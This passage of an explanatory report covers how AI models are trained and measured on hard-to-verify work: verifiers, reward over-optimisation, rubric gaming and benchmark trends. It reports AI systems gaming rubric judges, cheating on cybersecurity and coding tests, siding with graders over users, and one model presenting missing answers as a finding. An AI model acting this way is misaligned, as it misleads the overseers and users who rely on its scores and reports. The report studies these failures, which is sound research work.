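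The verifier could still earn full reward on a bad proof by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they added its judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

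They then trained a model to write a proof followed by a criticism of it. The proof's quality counted for 76% of the reward and the criticism for 24%. If the proof was worthless, the model could still earn up to 24% of the full reward by saying so, but it earned nothing if it claimed the proof was correct. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them.

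As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find. Self-improvement usually stalls at this stage because the gap between generating and verifying closes. Shao and colleagues maintained this gap by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. A proof got full marks only if no run found a fault that the meta-verifier confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human markers entirely, and quality checks showed that its labels agreed well with those of experts.

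The finished model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with mathematicians grading its proofs. It also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own verifier graded the answers. The paper compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the self-criticism reward.

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

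All these verifiers can be wrong, and RL reinforces answers that score well even when they are bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI, measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised language models against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

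The true score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is called *over-optimisation*. The simplest case involves no RL. A model writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one that the small reward model likes best. The true score then follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of selection, and $\beta$ is the rate at which errors in the reward model eat into it. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83, the best of 150 gives 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000. RL follows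 a similar curve.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The usual safeguard, penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point, helped no more than stopping training earlier would have, although this may depend on the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends this work with a formula that includes the amount of preference data. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, which also used a large model in place of people.

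Random error can't easily explain the fall. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Gao and colleagues show that ordinary random noise would slow the rise in the true score but not reverse it. Bias can reverse it, because if a judge favours length, flattery or claims of correctness, the model can keep adding these even after its answers stop getting better.

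### How models game a rubric

Two 2026 studies from Scale AI, the company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured the same pattern in rubric training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

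On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Strictness alone would have lowered the stronger judge's scores throughout training, so it cannot explain this fall. The stronger judge's own errors may have grown during training, but the model's answers had also become more alike and formulaic.

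*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined grading errors on individual criteria. Before training, the grader, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria, as judged by a majority of three stronger models. But among the criteria for which the model being trained newly gained credit, all three stronger models rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. An error rate measured before training can therefore badly understate how much of the improvement will be false.

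The judge's most common mistake was giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example. It also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one.

Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, helped a lot. In medicine, the share of new credits that were false stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't climb. The model trained with this judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended, with a score of 0.316, while the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. This is some of the better 2026 evidence that rubric training can improve medical answers, because HealthBench's criteria came from physicians and were separate from the training rubrics.

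But better judges didn't make up for a bad rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models judge medical answers using the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

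These judges are still AIs, and AI judges and human readers had very different preferences for the stories described in the section on transfer. Without human graders, the studies can't show which version was better. They do show that a gain measured with the training rubric is weak evidence of better work. The same concern applies to research planning. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project that used rubrics to train "AI co-scientists", whose researchers noted that self-graded gains might not hold up under a stronger evaluator.

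The remedies tried so far reduce the damage but do not eliminate it. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones every time. With half of the criteria ignored, the 8-billion-parameter model's average science score late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without the change, but the score still fell well below its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training begins. Mixing in checkable tasks may also help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

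### Hard checks get gamed too

Answer keys and test suites don't prevent this behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of passes on an automatically checked cybersecurity benchmark involved cheating.

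AI models differ greatly in how often they cheat at ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan tests this and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models faced the same tasks, so the differences must come from the models and how their developers trained them, not from how easy the tasks were to check.

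RL may also make models more inclined to please whatever grades them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. When the models believed that the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, later versions sided with the grader more often. Such a model could perform well when graded, and that performance would give little indication of how it will behave on work that nobody can check.

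Hard and soft verifiers differ partly in how easily developers can repair them. A developer who finds a gap in a test suite can add a test, but a judge's preference for long answers is harder to remove because longer answers are often better.

### What experts had to supply

The methods made different tasks trainable, and they used experts' time differently.

| Method | Tasks in these experiments | What people supplied |
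|---|---|---|
| Reward model | General instructions and chat | Thousands of comparisons or more |
| Model verifier | College exam questions in many subjects | One reference answer per question, from existing exams |
| Rubric reward | Open-ended medical and science questions | Reference answers or criteria for each prompt |
| Self-criticism | Proofs in ordinary language | Scores for a sample of proofs and criticisms, until the last two rounds |

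Experts no longer have to mark every attempt. In one pass through 20,000 prompts with 16 attempts each, as in the medical training of Gunjal and colleagues, they would have to read 320,000 answers. Writing one reference answer per prompt means writing 20,000, which developers can reuse in every later run. This still takes a lot of skilled labour. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, and Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an investor's overview, describes companies that sell AI laboratories expert-written rubrics for healthcare, law and finance.

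Judging also costs money. Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for periodic tests because it cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. A laboratory with a larger budget could train against the better judge and, going by the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, would get more real improvement before the model turned mainly to gaming the judge.

More money does not help when nobody knows what a good answer looks like. Reference answers and the rubrics written from them require someone to know this in advance, so they can't be used for most original research and many long-range plans. The self-criticism method comes closest to working without that knowledge, since its verifier can find faults in a proof of a theorem nobody has proved before. But careful reading can reveal the faults in a proof, whereas a flaw in a business plan may not show until the company has tried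 it.

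## Benchmark trends: do checkable domains improve faster?

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve, including those that feel "squishier", such as the quality of Claude's code and its success on open-ended tasks. It used these two examples to argue that a stall in AI progress is unlikely. Toby Ord replied that hard-to-verify tasks have improved less than checkable ones and may level off at a lower level.

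Anthropic's examples come from its own engineering work, where much of the work can still be checked by running the code, so they are easier to verify than examples from advice or strategy would be. Anthropic also concedes in the essay that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals, and that nobody knows whether today's training methods can close that gap. It is optimistic because models were once bad at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles and then became good at both. Anthropic doesn't say how fast those skills improved, so the examples don't show whether they improved as quickly as mathematics and code.

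### A lower level, a slower rate or a lower ceiling

Hard-to-verify work could trail checkable work in more than one way, and which way it trails matters a great deal after a few years. Suppose AI can do checkable tasks that take a person 100 minutes, and this length doubles every four months. The table compares that domain with two others.

| Domain | Now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
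| Checkable work | 100 minutes | 107 hours | 6,827 hours |
| Same rate, but 50 times lower | 2 minutes | 2.1 hours | 137 hours |
| Same level, but doubling every 20 months | 100 minutes | 3.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

The domain that starts 50 times lower stays 50 times lower, so it is always about 23 months behind. The slower domain starts with no gap but is almost 800 times lower after four years. The verifiability thesis, as Wei and Karpathy state it, is about the speed of improvement, so it predicts a widening gap. If practice against automatic checks gave mathematics and code a single large boost, it would open a gap that then stayed the same size.

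Ord's suggestion of a lower ceiling is harder to test. Two S-shaped curves could both start at 1% and at first double every three months, with one levelling off at 100% and the other at 60%. After a year they would stand at 14% and 13%, and few benchmarks could detect the difference. After two and a half years they would stand at 91% and 57%. Anthropic's remark that it has not yet seen the curve bend is therefore compatible with Ord's view, at least for capabilities still far from their limits.

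### METR's nine benchmarks

The widest comparison of rates comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2025 it introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. The tasks were nearly all in software and research, so in July 2025 METR applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

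The method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. On METR's own tasks, each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute ones. For the many public leaderboards that give only one overall score per model, METR assumed the same slope and calculated which horizon would produce that score, given how long the tasks take people.

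| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar, about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently, by time between failures | About 0.6 doublings a year |

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which fits Anthropic's claim. Computer use looks like the second row of the earlier table, with a large gap in level but little or no gap in the rate of improvement.

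Neither gap is strong evidence about checkability, though. A program can also score the computer-use tasks, by inspecting the state of the machine afterwards, so the gap of 40 to 100 times is between two kinds of checkable work. Poor perception probably explains part of it. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that this accounts for the poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where models can read the text of the page.

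Self-driving is the only domain that improved clearly more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months compared with about three for contest mathematics. This fits Karpathy's version of the thesis fairly well, because a crash is easy to recognise but a car on a public road can't repeat the same junction a thousand times. The evidence is still weak, because Tesla's system is not a language model, its improvements have to fit on the car's computer, and METR had to measure it with an entirely different method.

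METR also had to leave out work where length doesn't predict difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a decline so small that the implied time horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. The finding of exponential growth everywhere therefore covers only domains where a time horizon makes sense.

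The data were rough as well. For the mathematics contest, METR used the time limit and the order of the questions to estimate how long each question takes. For OSWorld, it used the length of recorded demonstrations, adjusted for how often people failed. METR trusted the overall pattern more than the result for any single benchmark, and warned that the OSWorld result was especially uncertain.

### What the 2026 measurements add

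In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since it was published, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Horizons still differed enormously between domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

According to the same note, readers should take the error bars seriously. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test to measure well. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR therefore could not tell how far ahead checkable software work was at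 a time when its lead may have been growing fastest.

The page also shows that progress is uneven within software. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are similar in length and a program can score all of them, so the existence of an automatic check doesn't explain why GPT-5 always solved some and never solved others.

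Computer use has improved a lot since the scores METR used. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model, released in September 2026, a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Astra spent roughly 40 minutes on each task. These figures suggest that progress hasn't stalled, but they don't show whether computer use has caught up with mathematics and code, because OSWorld 2.0 is a newer version of the benchmark and the scores can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long people take on the tasks.

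### The acceleration of 2024

If practice against automatic checks speeds up progress, AI capabilities should have improved faster once laboratories began to rely on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an acceleration in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

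Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a cutoff date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated the test. For three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of working before they answer. (METR's horizon was on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means doubling at regular intervals.) The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

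In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the two rates at 14 and 6 ECI points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, a 20-point gap that would take about 17 months to cover at the faster rate and 40 months at the slower one.

Epoch AI suspects that this acceleration may not be general. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and where the laboratories were deliberately trying to improve. Work that is harder to verify may have gained less, but Epoch AI had no comparable data over time for such work, so this is an inference from the measures available.

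WeirdML, the measure that didn't accelerate, is scored by a program that checks how accurately the model's code classifies data, so it can't serve as the missing comparison with hard-to-verify tasks. Epoch AI attributes the lack of acceleration to WeirdML's limit of five submissions and its ban on outside tools, conditions that recent RL had not focused on. That explanation supports Karpathy's amendment, in which progress depends on what laboratories choose to train models to do as well as on what they can check.

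Even this limited finding rests on little data. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, and it could start its prediction test for WeirdML only in January 2025, after the first reasoning models were out. It could easily have missed a real change in slope.

The timing also leaves the cause unclear. Over the same few months, developers increased their use of RL, let models use more computing on each answer, and trained them to reason at length. A model that reasons for longer can catch more of its own mistakes, which would help most where mistakes are easy to detect. The acceleration could therefore come from checks during training, checks during use, or longer reasoning that has little to do with checks, and the trend lines would look the same in each case.

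### Why benchmarks that rise together can rise at different speeds

People who doubt that AI progress is very uneven can point to how similarly models rank across benchmarks. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model that does well at code usually also does well at mathematics and general reasoning.

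This is good evidence that a broad common factor runs through the scores. It counts against the idea that a model learns each skill separately, from its own practice tasks. It tells us almost nothing about relative speed, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the gains. In this invented example, five successive models take two tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|
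| First | 10 | 40 |
| Second | 30 | 41 |
| Third | 50 | 42 |
| Fourth | 70 | 43 |
| Fifth | 90 | 44 |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. But scores rose by 80 points in mathematics and by 4 in strategic advice.

Newer models also tend to be better at nearly everything, which pushes correlations up. Epoch AI points out that the models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only recent models could more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks. Epoch AI compared mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the figure of 0.68 describes agreement between mostly checkable subjects, not between checkable and hard-to-verify work.

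### Separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI also publishes ECI scores for single subjects, which look at first like the way to compare their rates of progress. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains why they can't do this. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's ability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

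Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$ from the general index and holds them fixed when it calculates a model's ability in one subject. Suppose general ability rises by 10 points, from 5 below a benchmark's difficulty to 5 above it. The predicted score rises from 12% to 88% if the slope is 0.4, but only from 38% to 62% if the slope is 0.1. Scores rise more in the first subject, but the method attributes the difference to the slope and records a 10-point gain in both. As a result, every subject appears to improve at the pace of the general index over the long run.

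The separate scores can show which models are unusually strong in a subject for their general level. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's model 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software, although its general score was lower than Astra's. Astra's two scores differ by six points, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace.

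Anthropic's models have long shown the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores in mathematics. Both subjects are among the easiest kinds of real work to check, so a difference that depends on which company built the model must have another cause. The obvious candidates are the companies' choices of data and practice tasks.

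### An index with four abilities

A single scale also has trouble with tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. In late summer 2026, researchers tried to fix this by extending the ECI to four abilities and placing groups of people on the same scales. They labelled the abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that require many actions), and legacy question answering (mainly old tests that researchers no longer run on current models). The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did, so the jagged frontier is more than noise around one general ability.

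On scientific knowledge, the leading models outperformed every human group, including committees of experts, although these tests measure breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On agentic tasks, models were roughly level with skilled generalists. They did worst, relative to people, on fluid intelligence, where they had probably passed the average person but still trailed experts. The tests that define this ability are abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, which a program can grade simply by comparing two grids of coloured squares. If checkability decided where AI is strong relative to people, these puzzles should have been among the first tasks that models mastered.

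That lag may already be out of date. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a newer set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. The testers were ordinary people rather than experts, and the four-ability index used different puzzles. Still, the thesis's defenders can fairly say that a checkable weakness did not last long once developers could work on it. The gap between the two scores is also a reason to be careful with trend lines, since some of the progress they record comes from better software around the model rather than a better model.

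The four-ability index is a shaky basis for comparing rates of progress. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that each new release in a family of models was usually better than the last at every ability. Strong data could override this assumption, but where data are scarce, the estimated progress comes from the assumption itself, and data are scarcest for the abilities that few people test. Even with this assumption, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecasts by months or years.

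### The work that benchmarks leave out

All these comparisons share a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Like the solved benchmarks that Wei cites, these tests mostly cover work that is easy to score, which METR points out also makes them easy targets for RL. With few hard-to-score tasks for comparison, it is hard to tell whether being easy to score causes faster progress.

Epoch AI's rules for combining scores narrow the sample further. Every benchmark in the ECI must have a score between 0 and 1, which excludes those that turn head-to-head votes into chess-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by models. The requirement is sensible, but it removes one of the few regular measurements of quality that don't depend on an answer key.

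Benchmark designers also choose when to test a domain. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, because a test that every model fails for five years is of little use. Domains where AI is stuck are therefore unlikely to get a benchmark, and the domains that do have one will show progress soon after it appears. This would make growth look faster and more uniform across domains than it is. It could hide slow progress on checkable tasks as well as on hard-to-verify ones, so it doesn't clearly favour either side of the dispute.

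What a benchmark measures can also change. Any task that a program can grade can be used for training, so a laboratory can train a model on tasks much like those in the test without ever seeing the test. METR wrote in its January note that creating gradable tasks that don't overstate performance on real work would require its staff to build more realistic practice environments than the laboratories do, which is hard.

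METR's nine benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, which it says are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also had almost no domains with short time horizons, so it could not tell whether AI tends to catch up or stay behind in the work it does badly.

There are signs of a gap when people judge the work themselves. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when it judges their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Both results describe performance at one point in time. Testing whether hard-to-verify work is also improving more slowly requires people to grade the same kinds of task, to the same standard, across several generations of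 models.

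## Work graded by people instead of programs

Epoch AI has begun to grade models this way on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff regularly do, and in November it again published results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and got about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

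*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round, meeting on average 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. At 65%, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that needed judgement, such as designing an informative experiment, interpreting results or picking up a house style from examples. Epoch AI graded every task by the standard it uses for employees, which makes the results easier to compare than a mathematics benchmark score and a reader's opinion of an essay. The results support the view that AI does worse at hard-to-verify work, but only roughly. Well-defined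 tasks are not always easy to check, and open-ended tasks are harder partly because the request leaves out much of what the client wants.

Some of the failures would also have been easy to catch. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A few lines of code could have counted the runs that hit the limit. Fable 5.1's failure in graphic design was more a matter of taste. It had many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it crammed so much into one chart that it was hard to understand, while Epoch AI's designer drew a simple one.

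A smaller trial in February 2026 had a similar mixture. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how the researcher Anson Ho tried AI on tasks from his own job. AI failed all of them. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved some of the text to one site but handled the footnotes badly. Anyone can check whether a footnote is in the right place, yet Ho gave AI only a 10% chance of completing the whole task by the end of 2026, and 50% by mid-2028.

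### From October to November

In November, Hong reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect a contractor to. Taken at face value, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between reports less than a month apart, and OpenAI's did not change.

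The two rounds are comparable only if the tasks and requirements stayed the same. With only 11 tasks, replacing two on which a model scores 30% with two on which it scores 90% would raise its average by about 11 points. Epoch AI has dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. OpenAI's flat score is some evidence that the test did not get easier, since an easier test should have helped both companies' models.

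If the rise is real, it is evidence against the idea that AI isn't improving at this kind of work. It doesn't show how fast AI is improving at the hard-to-verify part, because the average also covers coding and data analysis, and the gain may have come from those tasks. The gap between the two November models may be more informative. They roughly tie on the ECI, which consists mostly of tests that a program can score, but differ by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work. A research plan is equally hard for both companies to check, so the most likely cause is a difference in how they train their models, as with their differing strengths in mathematics and software.

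The failures in November's research tasks fit the theory better than the averages do. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An agent writing a research report has no failing test to prompt another attempt. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias will tend to stop too early, and a laboratory that used the model as a judge would reward the faults the laboratory wants to remove.

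### The same code judged twice

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of grading is an August 2025 study in which METR graded the same code first with tests and then by reading it. METR suspected that RLVR had made AI better at what automatic tests measure than at the rest of a programmer's job. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average.

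The developers had also written tests for their own solutions, and METR ran those tests on the agent's code without showing them to the agent beforehand. The agent passed 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 57%. METR then read 15 of the submissions and judged that the project could not have accepted any of them without substantial further work.

| Fault | In the 11 that failed the tests | In the 4 that passed |
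|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting, style or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

METR learned a lot from the tests about whether the code worked, but little about anything else. It estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the task from scratch. Code that a project can't accept may therefore still save time. However, METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original solutions.

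The table supports the verifiability thesis less than the headline result does. Programs called linters find most errors of formatting and style, and other programs measure how much of the code the tests cover. Formatting, style and test coverage are therefore about as checkable as anything in software, yet the agent got them wrong at least as often as it wrote brittle or unreadable code, which a person has to read to notice. The agent's success seems to have depended less on whether the work could be checked than on whether its training had rewarded that work, which is closer to Karpathy's amended version of the thesis.

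With only 15 submissions, the percentages are imprecise. If 18% of the agent's work were usable, a sample of 15 would still contain no usable submissions about 5% of the time. If half of the submissions that passed the tests were usable, four in a row would still be unusable about 6% of the time. Both projects were also mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules, and METR gave the agent only basic tools.

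METR later looked at SWE-bench, a popular set of programming tasks that developers use to compare models, and found that projects would also reject many of the solutions that pass its tests, so the problem extends beyond two demanding projects. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and coding was among the strongest areas in Epoch AI's October round, where work was also held to the standard expected of an employee. METR thought the softer qualities might be improving at a similar pace while lagging behind. It had seen agents make decent but incomplete progress on them, which doesn't show up when work is simply marked "not usable".

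### Progress that a pass mark hides

A researcher tested that possibility in 2026 by giving 12 OpenAI models, from an early GPT-3 model to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, with one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network that picks a winner after seeing only six pixels. The debaters choose their pixels by searching ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does.

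The researcher scored the attempts against 14 requirements. GPT-3 got lost almost immediately. GPT-3.5 could define the judge, but either failed to train it on so few pixels or made other basic mistakes, such as having the debaters play at random. GPT-4 Turbo often left the difficult parts as empty placeholders. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a working search and debate, in one attempt out of three. Attempts by o3 and GPT-4.1 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

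Judged only by whether the experiment worked, the models failed almost every time until GPT-5, then improved suddenly. But the number of requirements they met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Simple arithmetic gives the same pattern. Suppose a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements. If that chance is 50%, it meets all of them about once in 16,000 attempts. At 80% it succeeds 4% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 49% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 87% of the time. The improvement from 50% to 80% is the largest of these steps, but it raises the success rate by only about four percentage points.

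The researcher also concluded that this task would have looked unsuitable for RL in 2023, because models' attempts were all so bad that a verifier could barely have distinguished between them. The same 14 requirements became a useful score once models could produce partial solutions. Some tasks that people now call unverifiable may likewise seem so only because models' attempts are still too poor.

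That is plausible for some tasks, but the example is a favourable one because the 2018 paper describes the experiment, most of the work is programming, and someone who knows the correct result can list what it requires. Nobody can write such a list for a research idea that no one has had yet. The example shows how steady progress could go unnoticed in daily use, but one task with 36 attempts can't show whether research taste is making such progress.

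Epoch AI's results show the same pattern. In November, no model met the employee standard on any task, so a pass-or-fail score would have been zero even though one model had met 82% of the requirements. But partial scores can overstate progress. As Hong and colleagues point out, a model that scores 65% may have met mostly the easier requirements. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. The last third of the requirements may therefore take longer to meet than the first two-thirds did.

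### Tests across many occupations

Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual work. OpenAI built a much broader test, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. In each occupation, people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. Other experts compare a professional's work with an AI's on the same task and pick the better one or call a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two other tests as they stood in February 2026.

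| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% wins or ties |
| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI model with a rubric | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia | 29 hours | Experts, against the freelancer's work | 4% |

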